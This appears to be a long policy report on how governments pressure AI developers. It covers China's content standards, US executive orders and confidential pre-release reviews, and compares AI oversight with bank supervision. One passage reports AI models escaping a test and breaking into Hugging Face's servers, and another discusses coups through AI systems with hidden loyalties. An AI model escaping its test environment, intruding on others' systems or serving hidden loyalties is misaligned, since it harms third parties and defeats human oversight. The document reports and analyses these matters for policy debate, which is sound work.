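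Officials have also summoned AI services publicly. In April 2026 the CAC announced that local offices had summoned three ByteDance services, the apps Jianying and Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI, for failing to label AI-generated content properly. MLex (2026) reported that the offices ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised staff. The officials were enforcing a published rule, so other companies could check their labels against it.

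### Why the pressure comes in waves

The legal scholar Angela Zhang offers the best-known explanation of these swings in *High Wire* (2024), a book on China's regulation of its technology companies. Zhang argues that power is concentrated in China's top leaders, who depend on lower agencies for information. When the leaders want growth, agencies hesitate to act against successful companies, and problems build up. When the leaders signal displeasure, agencies compete to show loyalty, and several may crack down at once. The damage to investment and confidence eventually pushes the leaders to ease the pressure, and enforcement becomes lax again.

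Ant fits this account well. Regulators let its lending grow for years, then four agencies acted together within days of Ma's speech. After the crackdown hurt the technology industry, the government softened its tone, and in February 2025 Ma sat in the audience when Xi met private entrepreneurs. The account also explains why agencies might act without a direct order.

The theory of cycles explains the chip cases less well. Purchases of Nvidia chips depend on American export controls and on how good Chinese chips have become, so official pressure can rise or fall without any change in attitude towards Chinese technology companies. The theory is also easier to apply in hindsight than to use for prediction, because it does not specify how much damage will persuade the leaders to relax.

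### A warning without an appeal

The best argument for the summons is speed. If an app is leaking millions of users' addresses, officials can tell its managers to stop the leak that afternoon and consider penalties later. A summons can also spare a company a penalty. Draft CAC rules, translated by DigiChina as *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* (2022), would impose no penalty for a minor violation that the company promptly corrects and that harms nobody. A publicised summons also gives customers and competitors a chance to object, which an American bank examiner's private remark does not.

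The objection to these interviews is that a company loses most of its procedural protection if it gives in at this stage. Under the same draft, a company facing a penalty can learn the facts and reasons and respond to them. It can also request a hearing over a large fine or a revoked licence, and seek administrative review or sue over the penalty. Article 37 lets officials hold the interview before they decide on a penalty. The 2017 rules already allowed this, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2017). A company that drops a product after the interview may therefore never receive a decision it can appeal.

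These talks leave some records, despite the common complaint that they leave none. The 2015 rules put a summons on the company's file, and the 2022 draft requires officials to transcribe an interview held before a penalty. But the agency keeps these records and decides what to publish. Nobody outside the government knows how many summonses go unannounced, so the published cases may be unusually serious or useful as warnings.

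The complaint about confidential supervisory pressure applies fully to window guidance. A company that receives an instruction by telephone may have no record to show a court, its shareholders or the next official who asks why it acted. Didi's American investors sued the company, alleging that it had concealed the regulators' warnings from them, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $740 million to settle.

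## How have governments pressed AI developers over the political content of their models?

A government that dislikes an AI model's answers about politics can write a public rule, set conditions on what it buys, open an investigation or complain. China relies on rules with numerical tests. American officials have mostly used purchasing power, consumer law and demands for documents. India's government pressed Google with an advisory that had no legal force. There is far more evidence of what governments asked for than of whether models' answers changed as a result.

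### China's question banks

Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that China's Interim Measures of 2023 govern generative AI services directly, while more technical documents supply the details. The main one is now a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their registration and testing.

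The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", for example by inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image or spreading false and harmful information. The others include discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. A company writes its own test questions, draws a sample and checks its model's answers.

| Test | Questions the company must write | Smallest sample | Result needed |
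|---|---|---|---|
| General content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model must answer questions on subjects including China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a general-purpose chatbot can't pass by refusing everything political. It has to discuss China's system of government without producing any of the listed content.

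The pass marks are loose enough that a model could answer every question about separatism and still pass. A company needs only 20 must-refuse questions on each of the political and discrimination risks. If 20 of its 500 questions concern separatism, a random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them, and the model may answer 15 of the 300 without failing. But a company would be unwise to rely on this, because regulators and outside evaluators can use the same standard for their own tests.

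The standard also restricts training data. If more than 5 per cent of the content sampled from a source is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not train on that source. A source can be a whole website, so one objectionable article in fifteen would exclude a newspaper. Companies must also filter their training data, and the standard suggests using a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

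Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and other companies helped draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the police ministry. Unlike companies that receive window guidance, developers know the thresholds, but they still have to guess what an official would regard as harming the national image. CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

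### What the US government asks of its suppliers

American officials could hardly impose such a test on every chatbot, because the First Amendment protects political speech from the government. They have more freedom to set conditions on what the government buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells agencies to buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only if their developers follow two principles.

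The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The order names one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images, which would be a fault under any reasonable standard of accuracy. But the order also counts as DEI the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists study and debate.

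In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, instructions for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Large developers typically produce most of this already.

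Agencies may ask for more when the planned use calls for it, for example when a chatbot will serve the public. They can request the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question), a description of what the model's filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. They can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with any other government's regulations. They should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract and, under the order, charge the vendor for removing the model.

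Budget officials held listening sessions with industry before issuing the guidance, according to GovExec (2025). The guidance is milder than the order's title suggests, and it restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for its own contracts. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

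Neither document sets a pass mark, so a vendor knows which papers to hand over but not how an official will judge a disputed answer about, say, unconscious bias. Because the agency decides whether the vendor has broken the principles, a cautious vendor may avoid more than the principles forbid.

### Can a buyer change everyone's model?

The order presents this as ordinary purchasing. It says the government "should be hesitant" to regulate models in the private market, but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This reasoning has considerable merit. An agency that uses a chatbot to explain pension rules has good reason to keep party politics out of it, and a vendor that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. The terms are also public, and a developer can keep an ideological judgement in its models if it discloses that judgement.

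The counter-argument is that developers usually sell one underlying model to everybody, because training a second is far more expensive than writing a separate system prompt for the government. Suppose a developer earns $40 million a year from federal contracts, and a separately trained federal version would cost $60 million a year (the figures are invented). It won't train the federal version, and if changing its only model would lose it less than $40 million of private business, it will change the model for everyone.

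The order covers how developers build their models, so it applies to both training and prompts. Trump also seemed to have more than federal purchases in mind when he signed it. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

The purchasing argument is convincing for instructions that affect only the government's copy of a model, but much weaker for training. The guidance could have reflected this difference by telling agencies to accept a suitable system prompt wherever one would solve the problem. It lists customisable instructions as something agencies may ask about, but does not say that they are enough.

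### From purchasing to consumer law

A year later, federal officials seemed less hesitant about the private market. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a policy statement covering AI systems that answer users' questions, whoever buys them. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports the FTC's reasoning that consumers expect such systems to aim for the truth, so a company that secretly steers answers for ideological reasons may be deceiving them.

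The FTC's main example was Colorado's AI law, under which companies can be liable for discriminatory outcomes. A developer that changed its model's answers to comply with that law might be deceiving users under federal law. Telling users about the change would presumably solve the federal problem, as it does under the purchasing order.

A policy statement does not bind companies as a regulation does, but it indicates what the agency might sue over. Federal buyers can already ask vendors what they changed for other governments, and the FTC could use the answers to decide where to look. Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about the proposal, and Google declined to comment. The FTC accepted comments until 31 July but did not say when it would issue a final version.

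### Missouri's letters about a ranking

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had already tried a similar theory on much weaker facts. On 9 July 2025 he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how their chatbots responded when asked to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". According to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last.

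Bailey called this a "straightforward historical question" and objected that the answers ignored Trump's support for Israel. JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* notes that the chatbots had cited the word "shylock" and the far-right activist Nick Fuentes. Any such ranking is an opinion, and someone could reasonably give either side's evidence more weight. MRC Free Speech America, an advocacy group, had put the question to six chatbots. One refused to answer, according to American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025), a conservative opinion article.

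Bailey demanded all internal records on how the companies selected, curated or censored the inputs to their models, which could cover nearly everything about training. He cited Missouri's law against deceptive business practices and said the companies might lose a federal legal protection for platforms that host other people's content. He applied this pressure publicly, by publishing the letters, but no law gives Missouri authority over how chatbots rank presidents.

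The companies would probably have had a strong defence in court. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar, told Platformer in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that Bailey could not use the threat of a consumer investigation to change how companies' products rank Trump. She relied on *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court held that regulators may not coerce companies to suppress someone's speech. Yet OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment or did not reply. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School said the legal rule doesn't matter much if companies find it politically safer to appease officials.

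Bailey had not written to Elon Musk's xAI when Platformer published its article, although xAI's chatbot, Grok, had just been calling itself "MechaHitler". If antisemitism had been the only concern, xAI would have been an obvious company to write to. Unequal treatment like this can reveal a pretext, and here anyone could see it without access to confidential files.

### Congress asks about earlier pressure

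On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. He was investigating whether the Biden administration had pressed AI companies. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* says that he wanted all the companies' communications with that administration about moderating or suppressing content.

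The request covered January 2020 to January 2025 and included material on "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. Engadget and Platformer both call these demands subpoenas, which are legally enforceable. But the House Judiciary Committee, in a list it published, labels other demands as subpoenas and not these, so they were apparently only requests. The chairman could have followed them with subpoenas.

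The inquiry had a proper purpose, since secret official pressure on AI companies is worth exposing whichever party applied it. But the inquiry could itself put pressure on developers. The committee can't order a developer to retrain a model, but an engineer who knows that politicians may read old emails about reducing bias has a reason to avoid the subject.

Jordan extended a related inquiry in 2026. On 16 March he reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that existing subpoenas covered their dealings with foreign "censors" such as the European Commission, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). By then, the companies had handed over thousands of documents.

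### India's two-week permission rule

In early 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Outlook India reported that Gemini answered clearly about Modi but not about Trump or Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, when asked similar questions. India's junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said on X that the answer about Modi broke the country's internet rules and several criminal provisions. Google replied that it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini might not always be reliable.

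On 1 March the ministry issued an advisory asking platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. It also asked them to prevent bias and threats to elections. Sinha (2024) points out in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* that the advisory cited no law that would let the ministry require permission, and that no Indian law defined "unreliable" AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also notes that advisories are not binding rules in India.

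Chandrasekhar said on 4 March that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and not to start-ups. He then suggested that platforms could protect themselves from liability by seeking permission, which made a supposedly voluntary step hard to refuse. On 15 March, after protests from industry, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024).

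In a less visible part of the case, the government sent Google a notice about the Modi answer. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query*, Chandrasekhar said that Google had apologised in response and admitted that Gemini was unreliable. This is the minister's account of a private exchange, and he had an interest in presenting it as a surrender. Google's public statement suggests that it changed something, but does not make clear whether it removed a mistake or an opinion.

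### Measuring what models will and won't write

Some of the best evidence about political restrictions comes from models' refusals. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published a test of ten commercial models from companies including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Board made seven kinds of request, such as writing a critical pamphlet or limerick and giving reasons to join a protest. All were in English and made as a user in Australia, where such criticism is legal.

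The Associated Press's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the chatbots tested were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Japan, Chile and the United States than in China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand. Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles III, but not against China's leader or Thailand's king. The test used only seven requests, but the pattern held for the chatbots as a group.

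The Board could not determine why. Companies may have weighed the legal risk of offending these governments, or the models may have absorbed the restrictions from their training data. A study published in *Nature* in May 2026 makes the second explanation plausible. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one, but when they asked in Chinese, it said the answer depended on how one defines democracy. They found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots' answers. However, a government that fills the internet with its own views can affect a foreign model without contacting the developer.

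Developers also run their own tests. One method is to give a model paired requests from opposite sides, such as an essay for a tax cut and another against it, and compare the length, quality and tone of the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic published political-bias tests in autumn 2025, between the executive order and the budget office's guidance. They may have wanted to reassure federal buyers, or other customers, since people of every political persuasion dislike a biased product. A developer that writes the questions and chooses the grading method can make its model look good, even without meaning to.

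Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If one request rests on a false claim, a model that writes equally confident essays for both sides will score well for balance but mislead one of the users. The two principles in the US order can conflict in this way.

### Why a changed answer doesn't prove pressure

On 29 September 2026 Trump launched a US government chatbot on the website America.gov. Asked about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it contradicted his claim to have won, replying that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result. A day later it answered the same question by saying that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections".

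The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the chatbot's settings. An official may have ordered the change because the answers embarrassed the President. Alternatively, staff may have acted without an order after Democratic politicians shared the answers, or added a general rule against political topics. The chatbot kept contradicting Trump about inflation, which suggests that nobody had instructed it just to agree with him. Even if an official did intervene, the government was changing its own website rather than pressing a private developer.

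When a less publicised answer changes, the cause may also be chance, because a chatbot can respond differently to the same question. Suppose it refuses a question 30 per cent of the time. Someone who asks once on Monday and once on Tuesday has a 21 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.3) of getting an answer and then a refusal, even though nothing has changed. Asking 100 times on each day would show whether the refusal rate had changed, but not why.

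It would help with the second question to compare chatbots before and after the pressure with chatbots whose developers faced none, as researchers have done with banks. MRC's 2025 test included Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose makers were not among the four companies that received Missouri's letters.

But the letters were public, so xAI might have changed Grok to avoid receiving one, in which case the comparison would understate the letters' effect. The President also signed his order two weeks after Bailey wrote, which gave every company that sold to the government another reason to change its model. And if a chatbot has since been updated, nobody can now establish how it answered before 9 July 2025 unless someone saved enough of its answers from that time.

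## Could confidential oversight of AI developers become a tool of political control?

Most of the known pressure on AI developers over political content has been public. Bank examiners work in private, and in 2026 the US government began to deal with AI developers privately too, under rules it has not published. No one has shown that an official used this process for a political purpose, but the banking cases raise the question of how easily one could.

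### Who oversees AI developers in December 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page text calls for internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to receive the auditor's reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

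The companies later agreed to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors report to each company's directors rather than to officials. But the companies agreed the dates with a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, so officials will still see which companies miss them.

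Some evaluators already work inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners stationed in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR's access at Anthropic resembles that of bank examiners, but unlike bank regulators, METR cannot fine the company or block a merger.

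The US government's review began with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. The test sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". A participating developer lets the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before anyone else gets access. "Trusted partners" may then get access before the public does.

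The White House finished the framework for these reviews in August but would not publish it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says an official conceded that the framework was not classified. The non-profit, which campaigns against authoritarian government, sued for the text under freedom of information law. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) found that they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government later declined to produce key documents. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its reports.

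The European Union relies on binding law. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's highest court. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, but it does not appear to stop a developer from disclosing what the Commission asked of it. US banks usually cannot disclose their supervisors' requests.

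| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | What outsiders cannot see | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Auditors' findings, unless a company publishes them | None in law |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Passages the company redacts | Bad publicity |
| US review before release | Not on paper | The framework, the threshold and the trusted partners' names | None in the order, but officials have used export controls |
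| EU AI Act | Yes | Trade secrets and other protected information | Fines and restrictions on a model |

### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could take a model off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, within ninety minutes according to Protect Democracy. The department relied on a power over exports that it had never used to control access to an AI model.

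Five Democratic senators questioned the decision in a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). They wrote that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, which later accounts called a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic and the department then negotiated privately for 18 days. Some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The senators asked what authority the administration had for any model changes it requested "formally or informally". They evidently did not know whether Anthropic had agreed to any.

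Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have had the treatment of Anthropic in mind, and that the review is therefore voluntary in name only. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The think tank, a critic of Trump, is probably right that Anthropic's treatment gave OpenAI a reason to comply, though one forced shutdown does not show that officials would punish every refusal. The think tank also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

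### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic was already in an open dispute with the Pentagon. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and wanted to use the models for "any lawful purpose", a phrase Gizmodo quotes. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that may endanger the government's systems.

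The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

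The Pentagon has some reason to worry about a supplier that can change a model the army depends on. But a buyer with that worry can choose another supplier. A formal designation goes further than changing suppliers, and other companies could see what had happened to one that insisted on its own terms.

The designation, the disagreement behind it and the courts' reasons were all public, so Anthropic had a government decision to challenge, and it won in one court. If an official had instead hinted that Anthropic's next model would pass review faster without those terms, a judge might have had nothing to examine.

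### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the codes that protect data. The agency also wanted them to leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

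The public could read the companies' reply but not the agency's request. The NSA has good reason for caution, because criminals could exploit a weakness before banks and hospitals fix it. The agency also breaks foreign codes, so it may benefit when others don't know about a weakness. Neither interest is partisan, and nothing in the reports suggests a wish to influence American politics. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since other countries and companies may make the same discoveries.

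The request is more troubling because the NSA also helps set the threshold for reviewing models before release, so a company that refuses may wonder how the next review will go. The bank that refused to give up refund anticipation loans had a similar problem, because the FDIC also decided whether the bank could buy failing banks. Nobody has reported that the NSA linked its request to the reviews, and the companies' statement suggests that they felt free to do less than the NSA asked.

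### The worry, premise by premise

The fear that oversight could become political control rests on six premises:

1. An overseer has secret access to the developer or its models.
2. Its standards are vague.
3. It can impose a costly sanction.
4. The developer may not speak about what happens.
5. An official wants something outside the overseer's mandate.
6. The developer complies by changing systems that millions of people use.

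If all six were true, an official could alter what much of the public learns from AI, and hardly anyone outside would know.

Officials have confidential access to AI models, but it is narrower than a bank examiner's access to a bank. The US review gives them a model for up to 30 days. The published terms do not let them work inside the company all year, read its files and question its managers, as a bank examiner can. The people with that sort of access, such as METR's staff, work for private bodies that can publish their findings.

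It is harder to say whether the standards are vague, because unpublished rules can still be precise. The large companies that have read the framework may know exactly what it requires. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so a small developer has to guess. The FDIC's auditors could compare officials' treatment of payday lenders with written policy, but outsiders can't make such a comparison for the AI review without the framework.

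The sanction is clearly severe. In June the Commerce Department cut off all users of two of Anthropic's models in a day, whereas the FDIC took about eight months to make one bank drop one payday lender.

The premise about silence is the weakest. OpenAI publicly said that it was holding back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". A bank could not safely have done the same. However, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the framework would probably include nondisclosure requirements. A developer could still expose an improper demand if these requirements covered only test methods and security flaws, but its position would be much closer to a bank's if they covered everything officials say during a review.

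Officials have openly pressed developers over their models' political answers, and the California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But no published document shows an official raising politics during a release review. Secret demands about content are "easy to imagine," as the Center for American Progress says, but the case against the FDIC rested on emails its officials had written.

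Companies often comply with government pressure. Banks dropped payday lenders as customers and stopped offering tax refund loans, and OpenAI changed its launch plans on request. But Anthropic went to court rather than accept the Pentagon's terms. AI developers' known concessions all concern who could use a model and when, not what it would say about politics. A change in a model's political answers would be easier to notice than a closed bank account, because anyone can compare the answers before and after. Finding out who asked for the change would be much harder than noticing it.

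The US government therefore has the means the argument requires, except perhaps the power to silence developers. There is no evidence so far that anyone has used those means to change a model's politics.

### How AI developers differ from banks

The OCC and the FDIC together supervise more than 3,600 institutions, while six companies signed the accord. Favouritism is harder to prove among so few companies, because a slow review of one AI model may reflect that model's faults. It also matters more in a small market, where delaying one company's model by a month could send its customers to a single rival. But a leading developer has more lawyers and attracts more press attention than a small bank, so it is better able to resist supervisory pressure.

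Risk is much harder to measure in AI than in banking. A bank examiner can count overdue loans, and regulators have long records of past failures. AI developers' tests become less useful as models improve. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether its model Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative. If the best evidence about a model is the opinion of a few experts, an official can easily disagree for whatever reason, much as bank examiners could when they assessed reputation risk.

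Developers have a better claim to free speech protection than most debanked businesses, because a chatbot's answers are words. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment covers those answers, and it may protect text that people create with a model more strongly than the model's weights. A developer would also know about the pressure, so it could more easily prove the causal link that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked. The model's users would get distorted answers without knowing the cause, much as debanked customers lose their accounts without knowing why.

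Finally, the government is an important customer for AI, while most banks have no comparable government sales to lose. It can put pressure on a developer through a contract as well as a review, and the same company may be negotiating both at once. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its contract for classified military work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

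### A release date for a favour

Suppose a developer has a new model that will earn $12 million a day (all figures here are invented). Government testers have found a way to make it write part of a computer virus, and the developer has fixed the flaw. An official tells the company that confirming the fix could take two days or 22. She then mentions that the model's answers about the President's new naval shipyard always include the cost overruns, and wonders aloud whether they have to be so negative.

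An extra 20 days would cost the developer $240 million. Stopping the model from mentioning the overruns unless asked would cost $3 million in staff time and lost customers. Complying therefore has the lower expected cost if the developer thinks refusing would raise the chance of the longer delay by more than 1.25 percentage points (3 ÷ 240). If refusing would raise it by 5 points, the expected cost of refusing is $12 million, four times the cost of complying.

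The official records would look proper because they would show a real flaw, a repair and a successful retest. If the developer refused and waited 22 days, the records would make the agency look careful. An investigator could look for a rival whose model had the same flaw and passed in two days, but there may be no such rival, and the test results may be classified. A member of the public who asked about the shipyard would get a pleasant answer that contained no false statements.

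If the official did offer that exchange, the offer would probably be unlawful under *Vullo*, the Supreme Court's ruling on the NRA and its insurers. The developer could testify to the conversation, but it would be suing people who will review its next model, and the 20 days would have passed long before it won. The developer might also change the answer before anyone asked it to.

The official might also ask the developer for a favour that does not involve speech, such as accepting a particular company as a trusted partner, which would give that company a head start on its competitors. The Center for American Progress imagines a version in which one political party gets a new model before an election and the other does not. The excluded party would find it hard to complain if it did not know who the trusted partners were.

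### The danger of leaving it to the companies

Weak oversight would leave the same power over models with a few executives and engineers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most serious version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check. The paper gives three ways a coup might happen: leaders could openly deploy AI systems loyal to themselves, insiders could build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust, or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities for its own use.

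Hidden loyalties are a strong reason to let outsiders inspect developers closely, because an executive who had planted one would not report it. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state as well as heads of companies. An inspector who answers only to the president is a poor safeguard against the president, though he or she may catch a disloyal engineer. The US review also gives the government exclusive access to new models for up to 30 days, a small and temporary form of the third danger. Davidson and his colleagues' argument therefore supports inspection by several bodies that do not share a boss more than it supports secret review or no review.

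Accidents also strengthen the case for official powers. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, reconstructed how about 700 AI agents had taken part. Mackenzie Arnold, managing director of US policy at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, said at a discussion the institute held on such failures that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". According to the institute's published account, Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and more visibility into how companies use models internally. Protect Democracy draws a different lesson from the incident, noting that OpenAI and the evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks while the government's framework stayed secret. Both points are fair,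 but OpenAI chose to invite the evaluators, and another company might not.

Some secrecy is also necessary. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass a test whose questions they had seen. The critics largely accept this. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmarks. On 9 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included the Center for American Progress and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity urged Trump to publish the framework, but agreed that he might have to withhold parts of it. Their main demands concern its standards, structure and requirements. A developer that had received an improper request would need to know how long a review may last and how to contest the result, and this information would be of little use to an attacker.

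## Do records, delayed disclosure and independent review restrain informal pressure?

An official's private request is hard to challenge unless someone can prove that the official made it. Agencies and legislators have tried requiring officials to record their requests, publishing the records later, and having an independent body review them. These safeguards work best when officials believe they are doing nothing wrong.

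### Putting the request in writing

On 28 January 2015, after Operation Choke Point, the FDIC told its staff how they could ask a bank to close a customer's deposit account. Under the policy, which the FDIC OIG describes in its audit, examiners may not suggest a closure informally. They must put the recommendation in writing, explain the supervisory basis for it and address any law they think is being broken. Reputation risk alone is not enough. Legal staff must vet the recommendation, and the regional director must approve it in writing before anyone discusses it with the bank. Each quarter the regional directors report all such requests to the FDIC's board.

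The regional director's approval would not have stopped the Chicago region in 2013, because the director wanted the bank to drop the payday lender. The legal review might have stopped it, because neither he nor the field supervisor had asked the FDIC's lawyers whether the agency had grounds to press the bank, and the supervisor privately thought it had hardly any. The quarterly report would also have put the case before the board, whereas the region's monthly reports went only to division heads in Washington.

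But the Chicago region also applied pressure that the policy would not have recorded, because it did not involve a recommendation to close an account. In November 2012, a month before examiners visited the bank, the director withdrew his recommendation of a candidate for the FDIC's advisory committee of community bankers, citing the bank's work for the payday lender. The names are redacted, but the candidate apparently came from that bank.

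Regional directors reported no requests for account closures in the first two quarters of 2015. Examiners may have stopped asking for closures, or they may have asked in a form that did not count as a request. The policy also covered only deposit accounts, so it excluded refund anticipation loans, over which the FDIC had applied its heaviest pressure. According to Wainstein, a 2016 memo went further and required staff to put policy and supervisory recommendations on FDIC letterhead or in an examination report.

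Even the broader rule does not cover questions. An examiner who informally asks why a bank wants a certain customer can truthfully say that he recommended nothing. Japan's law lets a firm demand a written statement of an oral request, but a firm that fears the official might not ask for one.

### Bills that would require a reason

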